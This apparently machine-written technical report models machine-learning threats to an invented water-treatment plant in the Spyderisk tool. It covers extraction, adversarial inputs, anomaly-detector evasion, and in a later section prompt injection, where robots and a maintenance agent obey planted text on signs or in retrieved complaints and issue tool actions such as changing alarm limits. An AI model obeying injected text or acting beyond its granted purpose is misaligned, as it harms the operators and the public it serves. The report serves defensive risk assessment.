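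The attacker asks the endpoint for the dose for a 10-kilogram child and gets 0.68, which is w. Solving for y gives (14 × 0.68 − 5) / 3, or about 1.5. The third child received half the dose expected from the other children's records, perhaps because of a kidney problem.

Few attackers will know all but one of the records, and in a large dataset a single record usually has much less influence. The danger is greater when a model memorises unusual or repeated records. Foundjem and colleagues list leakage through memorised data among the threats they found missing from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

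The example also shows why extraction and reconstruction should be linked. Once the attacker knows w, they no longer need the endpoint. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that an attacker can study a stolen model offline and use it to extract more data, without the access controls and usage limits of the original system.

The analyst still has to decide how much harm each leak would do. The readings used to train the dosing model are probably not very sensitive, and another utility would gain little from the dosing rule because its river is different. For a chemical manufacturer, a model that sets temperatures and mixing times may contain the results of years of expensive trial and error. For a hospital, the training data may matter much more than the model. Spyderisk can represent these differences through impact levels, but only if the model, the business information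 and the personal records are separate assets.

### Models that an attacker can hold

The older entries for stolen devices and data already cover a thief who takes the computer from the utility's roadside kiosk and reads the dosing model's parameters from its storage. The analyst might expect encrypting the storage to remove the risk.

But the computer has to decrypt the parameters to use them, so a thief who can keep it running can query the model without opening the file. At ten predictions a second, the computer would answer 864,000 queries in a day, compared with the standard budget of 1,000 in Liu and colleagues' tests. Query limits at the main plant would not apply to these queries, and the plant's logs would not record them.

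The attacker can also measure the device while it works. A processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it handles, so the attacker can supply known inputs, predict how power use would vary for each possible value of one parameter, and keep the value that best fits the measurements. Repeating this for the other parameters can recover the model. If a decision tree takes longer to answer when an input follows a longer branch, the response time also gives a clue to which branch the input followed, even when the answer does not.

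Foundjem and colleagues list attacks of this type, known as side-channel attacks, as threats to computer hardware. These attacks take more skill and equipment than stealing a file, so the expert could give them a lower frequency. The matching pattern for power measurements would require a model running on a device in a place that strangers can reach, and it would include a locked building as a prohibited node. Disk encryption must not count as a control for this threat. Timing measurements may also work across a network, so they need a pattern without the physical location.

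### An extraction entry for the water works

Suppose the utility lets an outside consultant test the dosing model over the internet. The following entry is invented for this example and does not come from Spyderisk's knowledge base.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Matching pattern | An inference endpoint, the model behind it, the parameters that the model reads, and a person who can query the endpoint |
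| Prohibited link | The person already has permission to read the parameters |
| Cause | The person has low benevolence |
| Consequence | The model parameters lose confidentiality |
| Control strategies | A query limit with regular checks of the logs, or less detailed answers |
| Onward threats | Misleading inputs prepared on the copy; reconstruction of training data |

An honest consultant's password could also be stolen. Spyderisk gives a threat the likelihood of its least likely cause, so adding the stolen password to this entry would wrongly require both a dishonest consultant and a theft. The expert should write a second version of the entry whose cause is a loss of confidentiality for the consultant's credentials. A third version, for an eavesdropper, should require a loss of confidentiality for both the inputs and the predictions.

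If the consultant's benevolence is High, the likelihood of extraction by the consultant is Low. If the likelihood of password theft is Medium, the likelihood of extraction by the thief is also Medium. The parameters take the higher of these two levels, Medium.

A copy of the dosing rule can help someone attack the plant, even though the utility may consider the rule almost worthless. In the three-parameter example, an attacker can use the copy to work out that lowering the dose by 1 mg/l requires an organic-matter reading only 1 mg/l too low, but a temperature reading 50 degrees too low, which the operator would surely notice. The attacker can do this without sending the plant any suspicious readings. MITRE notes that such offline preparation is difficult to mitigate.

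Spyderisk can represent this advantage with two versions of the later attack, one with a copy of the model and one without. Suppose the attacker has a Low likelihood of being able to alter a river reading. The expert might limit the likelihood of the attack without a copy to Very low, because failed attempts would show up on the operator's screen. The attack with a copy needs both the copy (Medium) and the altered reading (Low), so its likelihood is Low. If the false dose reaches the pump and the impact is High, the copy raises the risk from Low to Medium.

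## Manipulated inputs to a working model

An attacker can cause a model to produce a wrong output by altering its input, without changing the training data or the parameter file. An input altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. The attack does not change the model, so unaltered inputs still produce the usual outputs.

### Finding a small change

Attackers usually want the change to be small, so that neither an operator nor a plausibility check notices it. Let x be the input, y the right answer, f the model and L the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves:

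maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The limit ε is the most that any single input value may change. The attacker adjusts the input to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the parameters.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It computes whether increasing each input value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings any value that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit.

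Imagine that the water works has a simple alarm for suspicious activity. It scales four readings to between 0 and 1, and sounds if this score is above 0:

score = 2a − b + c − 2d − 0.6

An intruder is tampering with the plant and wants to keep the alarm quiet. With ε = 0.1, the best change lowers a and c and raises b and d:

| | a | b | c | d | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | On |
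| Altered readings | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | Off |

Each change is small, but together they lower the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.6. Any ε above 0.05 would have been enough. An intruder who controlled only the input *a* would have to change it by more than 0.15.

The more inputs a model has, the smaller the change to each one can be. With 600 readings and weights of 1 or −1, moving each reading by just over 0.0005 would silence the same alarm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, which helps explain why changes too faint for people to see can cause image models to make errors.

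### Attacks without the parameters

FGSM and PGD need the model's parameters, but Bitton and colleagues describe several attacks that don't. As in model extraction, the attacker can change one input slightly and record how the score changes or, if the endpoint returns only "on" or "off", search for the readings at which the output switches.

A transfer attack may need very few queries to the real model. The attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data, prepares adversarial examples against it, and uses them on the real model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, even when their designs and training data differ. A query limit offers little protection if the attacker builds the surrogate from public data instead of the real model's outputs. Nightly retraining may not help much either, because each new version will probably resemble the last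 more closely than the surrogate did.

### Request, signal and scene

An altered input can enter through a network request, a sensor's signal or the physical scene the sensor observes. Each route requires different access, so each needs its own matching pattern.

| Entry point | Example at the water works | Access the attacker needs | Main parts of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network request | Sending false readings to the inference endpoint | The endpoint or the plant network | A person who can write the inputs, the endpoint and the model |
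| Sensor signal | Adding a voltage to the organic-matter probe's cable | The sensor, its cable or its radio link | A sensor or cable within a stranger's reach, and the model that uses it |
| Physical scene | Slipping a bottle of clean water over the probe | The place that the sensor observes | A space open to strangers, an "observes" link, the sensor and the model |

MITRE counts access to the physical environment where a system collects its data as one form of access to the model. Bitton and colleagues use a single capability, "sensor data access", for both falsifying measurements and placing objects in front of a camera. That is too coarse for a knowledge base, because placing an object in front of a camera requires no access to any computer, so firewalls, passwords and encryption do not prevent it.

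The scene attack also causes none of the older consequences. The probe in the bottle measures the water around it correctly, and its message arrives unaltered from the right sender. Only the new accuracy attribute captures the problem, because the reading no longer describes the river. A sticker on a road sign is even harder to represent, because the camera's picture of the altered sign may be accurate. The expert should therefore model the threat as caused by a stranger's access to the observed space. A locked building can be a prohibited node only if it encloses that space, because a camera in a locked room may look out on a public road.

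*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides manipulated inputs differently, separating scenes that corrupt a robot's perception, such as those with a patterned patch, from signs that the robot reads correctly but should not obey. This division is more useful for choosing controls, while a division by access is more useful for calculating likelihood. The scene pattern can serve both purposes if it includes two separate threats.

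*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes attacks at several points on small camera-guided cars. The researchers altered pixels just before they reached the model, corrupted the camera stream, changed the steering command after the model produced it, and projected false lane lines onto the floor. The projection and the altered command both caused large steering errors with little extra computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also disturbed the steering, but it slowed the car's computer because the attack program ran on it.

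The intruder in this attack had already broken into the car's software and knew the model completely. Such an intruder has little reason to calculate an adversarial example, because changing the steering command is simpler. Spyderisk already covers forged commands, so the network-request pattern adds most where an attacker can change a model's inputs but not its outputs.

### A weakness that no patch removes

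Unlike most software flaws, the alarm's weakness cannot be patched, because an intruder silences the alarm by exploiting the same weights it uses to detect real trouble. Robust training can reduce the weakness but cannot eliminate it, because the alarm must still respond to some changes in its readings.

The expert could encode this in Spyderisk by giving models a trustworthiness attribute for robustness, set to Low until someone has tested the model. Keeping this attribute separate from reliability lets the threat require both a fragile model and access to its inputs, so Spyderisk would not predict frequent wrong doses at a plant that no attacker could reach.

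The expert could instead follow Senior and Taylor and define a threat that is present wherever a malicious person can alter a model's inputs. The analyst cannot forget to enter such a threat, but can record that one model is more resistant to altered inputs than another only through a control.

Bitton and colleagues represent a vulnerability as an explicit fact in MulVAL. Their rule for an attack by yes-or-no queries has five preconditions: a malicious person, a model, an "evasion vulnerability" in that model, the ability to query it, and knowledge of its task. For ordinary software, scanners and public databases can supply the vulnerability facts. No public database lists a dosing model that a water works has just trained, so somebody has to enter the fact by hand.

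The table compares the encodings when an attacker's access to the inputs has a likelihood of Medium.

| Encoding | Untested model | Model that did well in tests | Analyst enters nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness attribute, Low by default | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Always-present threat | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Vulnerability fact | Attack possible | No attack, if the analyst leaves out the fact | No attack |

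The attribute is the best of these for Spyderisk, because its default is cautious but can be relaxed when a model has been tested. MulVAL's approach is precise, but a missing fact produces the same graph as a safe model.

A single robustness level can still mislead, because a model that withstands tiny pixel changes may fail against a large printed patch. Evidence of robustness to one should not raise the trustworthiness used for the other, and a separate attribute for each would prevent this. At the water works, a test result also applies only to the model tested, which the training server may replace that night.

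### Patches, screens and camouflage

Attacks through the physical scene have to work while distance, angle and light keep changing. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that handles this by reacting to the victim's movements. The attacker's car drives in front of a self-driving car and displays patterns on a rear screen. A camera tracks the victim's car, and if the car does not turn sharply enough, the software displays a stronger pattern. In a driving simulator, the attack led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also tested it on a small physical car. In the stronger version, the attacker already has the parameters of the victim's driving model or of a similar one, so a leaked or copied model makes the attack easier.

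*Off the Rails* (2026) reports tests of patches on driving planners in a benchmark of recorded scenes. On one driving log, the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These figures are all multiples of one twelfth, so the log may contain only about a dozen cases. The results across all the logs are stronger evidence, and there the rate of unsafe times to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner.

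Attacks designed in a simulator are less effective outside it. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), researchers covered a 1:18 scale model vehicle with camouflage film, and the attack succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of image model. They attribute the drop from the simulated results mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

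Some demonstrations also take place under easy conditions. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone filmed a pedestrian from a car travelling at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with over 90% confidence when they held blank paper, but missed them completely when they held the printed patch. The researchers acknowledge that they could not keep the weather, light and positions identical between recordings.

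An attack on road signs also has to last. In an outdoor test for *AdROD* (2026), a camera approached a stop sign from 20 metres away, and the patch began to work against an unprotected detector only at frame 126. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain why such a delay matters in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried to hide signs from four commercial car models in 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and the attack had no effect in 28. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although one attack worked every time on one car's sign recognition.

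Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign, once detected, until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To invent one, a single success is enough. Suppose there are 20 such moments and, for simplicity, that they are independent:

- A patch that hides the sign 95% of the time succeeds overall with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.
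- A poster that creates a false sign only 5% of the time succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Successive video frames are far from independent, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, an expert should not turn a success rate per image into a likelihood for the whole car. Hiding an object and making the system detect one that isn't there should be separate threats, with a lower frequency for hiding where the system stores past detections.

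### Hiding from an anomaly detector

In a factory or water works, an attacker may want to fool the attack detector. Physical relationships between sensor readings can make this difficult. When 100 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank and 80 flow out, the level sensor should show a gain of 20. If the attacker changes only the inflow reading, to 90, the flow readings imply a gain of 10 while the level sensor still shows 20.

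*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites research in which detectors rejected false data that ignored such links. It also cites attacks that avoided rejection by keeping the false data physically consistent. At the tank, an intruder can restore the balance by also changing the gain to 10. The links therefore hinder an intruder who controls one sensor, but an intruder who controls several can use them to work out exactly which values to write.

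Recent attacks also avoid changing the values a defender would check first. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) proposes misleading a detector about one sensor by altering the readings of its neighbours. It assumes the attacker knows which sensors the detector connects. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack that changes when messages arrive but not their values. A threat caused only by a loss of integrity would not cover this attack. Spyderisk already has a timeliness attribute for data, so the expert can add a second version of the threat caused by a loss of timeliness.

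In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) used recordings from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, which has 51 sensors and actuators. They model a false reading as the true reading plus a bias, and their method changes the values that most influence a detector's output. They generated 112,480 altered records, mainly to train better detectors, and report that such records significantly reduced detection. But the method requires full knowledge of the model under attack, and they applied it to stored data, so the experiment provides little evidence of what an intruder could do while the plant was running.

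*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that ran in real time on an industrial testbed. Replaying earlier, normal readings increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, because the replayed values did not fit the live ones. Attacks that followed the learned links between sensors required control of only some readings and worked against three types of neural-network detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* summarises a separate study on SWaT in which attackers hid real attacks by compromising an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.

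A matching pattern contains a whole number of sensors, so it cannot represent an average of 2.87. It can require two sensor nodes to match different assets, which would be more realistic than assuming that one false reading is always enough. If both sensors report over the same unprotected network, an intruder who can falsify one reading can falsify the other with almost no extra effort. Spyderisk's rule handles this well because it takes the lower of the two likelihoods, so when they are equal, the combined likelihood stays at the same level.

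The detector needs an entry as a process as well as a control, like the program that validates training data. The knowledge base can then represent a loss of accuracy in the detector's verdicts, and the expert can write a second version of each threat the detector is supposed to limit, with that loss as an additional cause.

### Inputs that use up computing time

An input can do harm by taking too long to process, even if the model's answer is right. Bitton and colleagues list this as a denial of service against the model, in which an attacker sends examples crafted to keep it so busy that other users cannot get answers. They define the threat but give no measurements of it.

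A model's exposure depends on its design. The dosing formula does the same few multiplications for any reading, so nobody can slow it down this way. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, so longer answers take longer. If the water works' maintenance assistant writes 50 words a second, an ordinary answer of 100 words takes two seconds, but a request that makes it write 60,000 words occupies it for 20 minutes.

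Spyderisk already includes overload among the consequences for a process, so the expert only needs to add a threat that leads to it. That threat's pattern should require a model whose running time depends on its input. A limit on the number of requests helps against a flood of messages, but it would not stop a single request that takes a lot of computation.

Small delays can matter in equipment that must react quickly. The cars that Nguyen and colleagues used had 33 milliseconds to process each image, so an input that took 40 would leave the car steering by old information. The expert should therefore link overload to a loss of timeliness in the predictions as well as a loss of availability.

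### Instructions hidden in data

In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions in the text it reads, without any small, calculated disturbance. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker changes the task before it reaches the model, for instance through a compromised task queue. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the task intact but places text, such as a notice on a counter, where it enters the model's data. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that mistakes writing on a wall for a legitimate task.

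In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs on a robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop. They photographed the scene in varying light and from different positions, and counted how often a model that could read images directed the vehicle to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
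| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

In one case, GPT-4o's response included a warning that the vehicle might collide with something if it moved forward, but then cited a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that moving was safe. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models.

Burbano and colleagues optimised the signs' wording and appearance. In a simulated drone landing, improving the colours and other visual features raised success against GPT-4o from 25.50% to 72.75%. Signs designed for a single view reached 84.35% on that view but only 48.44% on new images, whereas signs designed for many views reached 71% on new images. Poor text recognition can also weaken an attack. *When Prompts Control Robots* describes its success rates as an upper bound because its experiments fed the text straight to the model.

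Prompt injection may not involve a loss of integrity anywhere in the system model. When a robot obeys text on a sign, the sign contains what its author wrote, the camera works, and the model reads the words correctly. Liu and colleagues see the fault as one of authority, because the robot treats a description of the world as a command. They add that filtering out malicious text does not solve this, because even a harmless sentence may be one the robot should not obey. The knowledge base should therefore record the cause as an untrusted person's ability to add text to something the model reads, combined with the model's limited astuteness.

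Manipulated inputs can make a robot unavailable without causing a dangerous action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites attacks in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped or diverted from its task, even though its computer has plenty of spare processing time.

### What a model with tools needs

A classifier can output only a fixed set of labels, so its knowledge-base entry can list a wrong prediction as the final effect of an attack. The harm an agent can do depends on its tools and credentials.

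| Part of the entry | Alarm classifier | Maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pattern | The model, its inputs and a person who can alter them | The language model, its documents, a person who can add text to them, a tool and the credentials for it |
| Weakness | Low robustness | Low astuteness |
| First consequence | The prediction loses accuracy | The request to the tool loses authenticity |
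| Limit on the harm | The possible answers | Whatever the tool and credentials allow |
| Duration | Usually ends with the altered input | May continue through memory or changed settings |

Liu and colleagues describe the tool interface as the boundary where a model's output becomes able to trigger actions. MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. The expert should therefore make the tool a root node, so that Spyderisk creates a separate threat for each tool and the analyst can distinguish a forged database query from a forged change to an alarm limit.

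Liu and colleagues point out that after an attacker persuades the model, the robot still has to form a workable plan and be physically able to carry it out, so counting the model's compliant replies overstates the danger. For the maintenance assistant, the equivalent check is whether a tool exists for the action and accepts the request.

Suppose the utility adds customer complaints to the assistant's retrieval store. Spyderisk gives internet users Very low trustworthiness by default, so hostile text has a Very high likelihood. If the assistant's astuteness is Medium, a forged request to change an alarm limit has a Medium likelihood, the lower of the two levels. With a High impact, the risk is High. If an engineer withdraws the assistant's permission to change alarm limits, this threat disappears from the list, but the one for database queries remains.

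If an assistant summarises a hostile complaint and saves the summary to its memory, deleting the complaint does not remove the instruction it contained, and the assistant may retrieve that instruction for months. The expert can represent this by adding a "writes" relationship from the agent to its memory and a threat that carries the loss of authenticity into the saved text. Little research is available to guide the likelihood estimate. Of the 58 attack records on robots that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve perception and 29 involve the action interface, with some counted under both, but only two directly cover memory, retrieved documents and similar context.

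## How a wrong prediction reaches the physical process

Suppose the dosing model at the water works returns a dose that is a third too low. The cause may be poisoned training data, a manipulated input or an ordinary fault. The water is still safe at this point, because a wrong prediction does physical damage only when a machine or a person acts on it. The chain that Senior and Taylor encoded ends when the predictions lose accuracy, so the expert has to connect it to the equipment and people that act on them.

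The older entries cover much of the remaining path, because attackers can damage industrial processes without any machine learning. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) uses the example of FrostyGoop, malware discovered in 2024 that disrupted municipal heating in Ukraine and left over 600 apartment buildings without heat for two days. A faulty model that sent bad set-points to the same heating system could cause a similar outage, and the entries from the controller onwards would be much the same.

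### Four uses of a prediction

The links the expert needs depend on what the plant does with the prediction.

| Use | Result of a wrong prediction | What the expert can reuse | What the expert must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-point | The controller applies the wrong dose | The entry for a forged set-point | A version that starts from a loss of accuracy |
| Advice | The operator may make a bad decision | The operator's competence | A link from the prediction to the decision |
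| Alarm | The operator misses a real danger, or reacts to a false one | The consequences of the danger itself | Separate threats for missed and false alarms |
| Safety function | The plant keeps running when it should stop | The controls that the function is part of | The model as a process that can fail |

The older entry for a forged set-point ends with the utility losing control of the pump. That entry still applies if an attacker has chosen the dose through a backdoor. But if the model has simply made a mistake, the set-point is authentic and nobody else controls the pump. The new version should therefore end in a loss of reliability at the pump, a consequence that the steel-mill model already used for its furnace.

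A controller always follows its set-point, so this is a secondary threat. An operator who receives the same number as advice can reject it. Surridge and colleagues use primary threats where somebody makes a choice. Spyderisk already has a suitable attribute for that person, competence, which Phillips and colleagues define for an adult as the ability to do their job correctly even when given incorrect inputs. If inaccurate predictions have a Medium likelihood and the operator's competence is High, the likelihood of a bad decision is Low.

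A missed alarm does harm only if there is a real danger at the time, so that threat needs two causes, the wrong prediction and the danger. A false alarm needs no real danger, and can lead an operator to stop a plant that is working properly. When a model is used as a safety function, a wrong prediction also does harm only if there is a real danger, but there may be no operator who could still notice that danger.

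Surridge and colleagues point out that a process with several sources of input stops only if all of them become unavailable, whereas an error in any one source can cause errors in the process. At the water works, a fixed backup dose would help if the dosing model stopped responding. If the model returned a wrong number, the backup would help only if something compared that number with the backup dose.

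### Bodily harm in the medical-device extension

The Southampton group's 2025 extension for connected medical and diagnostic devices is the closest precedent for extending a threat chain to effects on a person's body. Senior and colleagues took six harms from EU guidance: absent, delayed or wrong diagnosis, and absent, delayed or inappropriate treatment. They modelled each harm as a consequence at the patient, who is an ordinary human asset in the system model.

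The extension could also reuse the existing types for clinicians, sensors and health data. The main additions were matching patterns and relationships, such as "treats" between two people and "definesTreatmentFor" between data and a patient. Spyderisk can use these to detect that a number in a file determines how much of a drug someone takes.

The harm depends on what is wrong with the data:

| Problem | Harm to the patient |
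|---|---|
| The data is corrupt | Inappropriate treatment |
| The data is unavailable | Absence of treatment |
| The data is out of date, and the patient uses it anyway | Inappropriate treatment, if the treatment needs current data |
| The data is out of date, and the patient waits for an update | Delayed treatment |

In the worked example, a person with type 1 diabetes measures their blood glucose and photographs a meal. Software in the cloud estimates the carbohydrates and recommends an insulin dose, which the person reads on a phone. With encryption and other common controls in place, inappropriate treatment still had a Medium likelihood and a High risk. Spyderisk traced this to an impostor sensor that could pair with the phone, particularly in a public place. Its false readings would make the app unreliable, then the cloud software, and finally corrupt the treatment instructions. Secure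 pairing lowered the likelihood to Low and the risk to Medium.

Senior and colleagues also take from EU guidance a distinction between weak security, which is inadequate for the circumstances, and restrictive security, which protects the device so strongly that it may endanger the patient. For example, a login screen on an insulin pump might keep out a paramedic as well as an attacker. In the diabetes example, the control strategy of waiting for current instructions prevents treatment based on old data but can delay treatment, which matters if the person needs insulin soon after eating. Spyderisk shows both effects and leaves the decision to the user.

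The extension assumes that there is no emergency and that a person reviews the results before acting. It excludes devices that pass their results directly to another device for immediate treatment. It is therefore a good model for a system that advises an operator on dosing, but the water works normally sends set-points straight to the pump. The expert can still model the harm as happening to a person, but has to leave out the step where a person decides.

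### The water works with and without a safety limit

Suppose the predictions have a Medium likelihood of being too low, and the operator does not intervene. The utility could add a safety limit that does not depend on the model, using a separate chlorine probe and a relay that closes the outlet valve if chlorine falls below a fixed minimum. To save money, it could instead connect the relay to the existing outlet sensor, which already supplies the training labels. In this invented example, the limit with its own probe has a Low likelihood of failing, and the existing sensor has a Medium likelihood of reading too high.

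| Link | No limit | Separate limit | Limit on the existing sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions lose accuracy | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Pump loses reliability | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Treated water has too little chlorine | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Limit fails to close the valve | No limit | Low | Medium |
| Customers receive under-treated water | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Risk to customers, if the impact is High | High | Medium | High |
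| Supply stops | Negligible | Medium | Medium |

The first two links need only the new version of the set-point entry. The knowledge base may not have a type for the water, so the expert would have to add one, with relationships to the pump that treats the water and the people who drink it.

The separate limit makes under-treated water less likely but interruptions to the supply more likely. If the supply also serves a hospital, the analyst might rate the impact of an interruption as High, which would make its risk High too.

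The limit on the existing sensor does not change the customers' risk, because if that sensor reads too high, the model learns from its readings to add too little chlorine and the valve also stays open. Spyderisk would find this connection automatically if the analyst has drawn the sensor as one asset with two uses.

But Spyderisk would report the same levels for a limit with its own probe if that probe also had a Medium likelihood of failing, because it takes the lower of the two likelihoods, which is still Medium. If the wrong doses and the probe failures each happened once a year, lasted a day and had unrelated causes, they would coincide about once in 365 years. Spyderisk's rule suits equipment that fails together, but it understates how much the utility gains by making the limit independent.

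A probabilistic risk calculation can account for a safety barrier, but someone has to choose the probabilities. *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System* (2025) compares how risk spreads in a Chinese train-control system with and without the protection of its interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. It sets the probability of risk spreading past the interlocking at 0.001. This value is an assumption, so the comparison provides no evidence of how well a real interlocking would withstand an attack.

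Process engineers also need finer distinctions than Spyderisk makes. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) describes a method that sets a target likelihood for each hazardous event and requires another layer of protection if the estimated likelihood exceeds the target. If Medium in Spyderisk means about once a year and each lower level is ten times rarer, Negligible means about once in 1,000 years, so Spyderisk could not show that a plant met a target of once in 10,000 years.

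The threat "loss of accuracy" also doesn't specify whether a dose is too high or too low. The expert should write a separate threat for each error, because a minimum chlorine level doesn't prevent an overdose.

### From the river back to the model

At the water works, each day's river water and doses produce the records used in that night's training. Senior and Taylor describe data as a key link between cybersecurity and AI, since both the training set and the predictions are data. In this plant, the path from the predictions back to the training set also runs through a pump, a tank of water and a sensor. The medical extension lets analysts draw the last step as a "senses" relationship between a sensor and its data. The expert would still need relationships from the pump to the water and from the water to the sensor.

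This path means that someone can change the model without touching a computer. Suppose a substance enters the river above the plant that the organic-matter probe detects but that uses up almost no chlorine. The source could be an attacker or a factory's new waste pipe. Take the earlier three-record example, where w was 1, and add a record from a disturbed day, with a reading of 3 and a right dose of 1:

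w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 3×1) / (1² + 2² + 3² + 3²) = 17/23 ≈ 0.74

When the river returns to normal, the doses are about a quarter too low. Yet every record is accurate, authentic and uncorrupted, so none of the existing consequences for data applies. The expert could add an attribute for whether training data represents the conditions in which the plant will use the model.

Once the loop is in the system model, Spyderisk's calculation can follow it and still finish, because likelihoods can only rise and have an upper limit. Suppose the only possible initial problem is a disturbed river, with a Low likelihood. The likelihood of a problem in the training data, parameters, predictions and pump then rises to Low, and a second pass around the loop changes nothing. If the analyst adds a cause of wrong predictions with a Medium likelihood, the likelihoods throughout the loop rise to Medium, unless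 a control or a second required cause keeps them lower. The calculation therefore accounts for problems that enter anywhere in the loop and reach every other part of it.

It does not show what happens on each trip. The next table assumes that the river always needs a dose of 2 mg/l and that each night's model learns only from the previous day's data.

| Source of the labels | What goes wrong | First dose (mg/l) | After 1 night | After 30 nights |
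|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outlet sensor | The first model is bad | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Outlet sensor that reads 0.3 mg/l too high | The sensor error continues | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| The previous day's doses | An intruder lowers the records by 1% each day | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.48 |

In the first case, the loop corrects the error because the sensor shows how much chlorine was missing and the software records the right dose. In the second, the error stays the same size. In the third, it accumulates, but a check comparing each new model with the previous day's would find a change of only 1%. If the first event were equally likely in each case, Spyderisk would report the same likelihood of wrong doses for all three.

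A longer training period slows these changes. With 90 days of records, one bad day has less influence but stays in the training set for three months. The physical equipment also adds delays. If water spends six hours in a tank before it reaches customers, the operator has six hours to notice a bad dose. Spyderisk gives an event the same likelihood whether it lasts ten minutes or three months, so an analyst who needs to know how quickly harm develops will have to simulate the physical process.

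### The CISA guidance

The main official guidance on these risks is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. It notes that plants typically use predictive models close to the equipment and in site-wide supervision, and language models in business networks.

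The guidance lists ten risks. Six of them bear most directly on the path from a prediction to the equipment:

| Risk | Place in the chain | What CISA asks of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated data, models or software | Causes wrong predictions | Control access, encrypt data and test the system before use |
| Drift | Makes predictions less accurate as conditions change | Monitor the model and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control |
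| False alarms | Distract staff and cause needless stoppages | Compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events |
| Overreliance | Reduces the operator's competence | Maintain manual skills and check outputs against other sensors |
| Decisions that are hard to explain | Make faults harder to diagnose | Log inputs and outputs, and use interpretable models where possible |
| Unreliable or invented answers | Give the operator false information | Involve people in critical decisions |

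The advice on false alarms matters because real attacks are rare. If a detector checks the water works every minute and is wrong 0.1% of the time, it produces about 526 false alarms a year. With one real attack a year, an operator could reasonably come to expect any given alarm to be false. The expert could represent this with a threat that lowers the operator's competence.

CISA asks operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. It also warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to take over. An operator who had to approve a new dose every minute would make 1,440 approvals a day and would probably stop checking most of the doses. If that reduced the operator's competence from High to Medium, the likelihood of a bad decision in the earlier example would rise from Low to Medium, the same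 as with no operator.

CISA therefore also asks for ways to return to conventional automation or manual control, and for plans that cover the new ways an AI system can fail. A list of threats from Spyderisk could be a useful starting point for these plans. The guidance also favours sending data out of the plant network to the AI system over giving that system permanent access. This would remove some attack paths, but a model that sets doses still needs a route back to the controller.

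Attacks on US water systems in 2026 showed why manual control matters. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported in July that some utilities had switched to manual operation and told customers to boil their water. By October, attacks had affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Many of the devices had default passwords or none, and should not have been connected to the internet.

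An analyst should not assume that manual dosing can replace a model for weeks while engineers clean its training data. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, takes this figure from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition.

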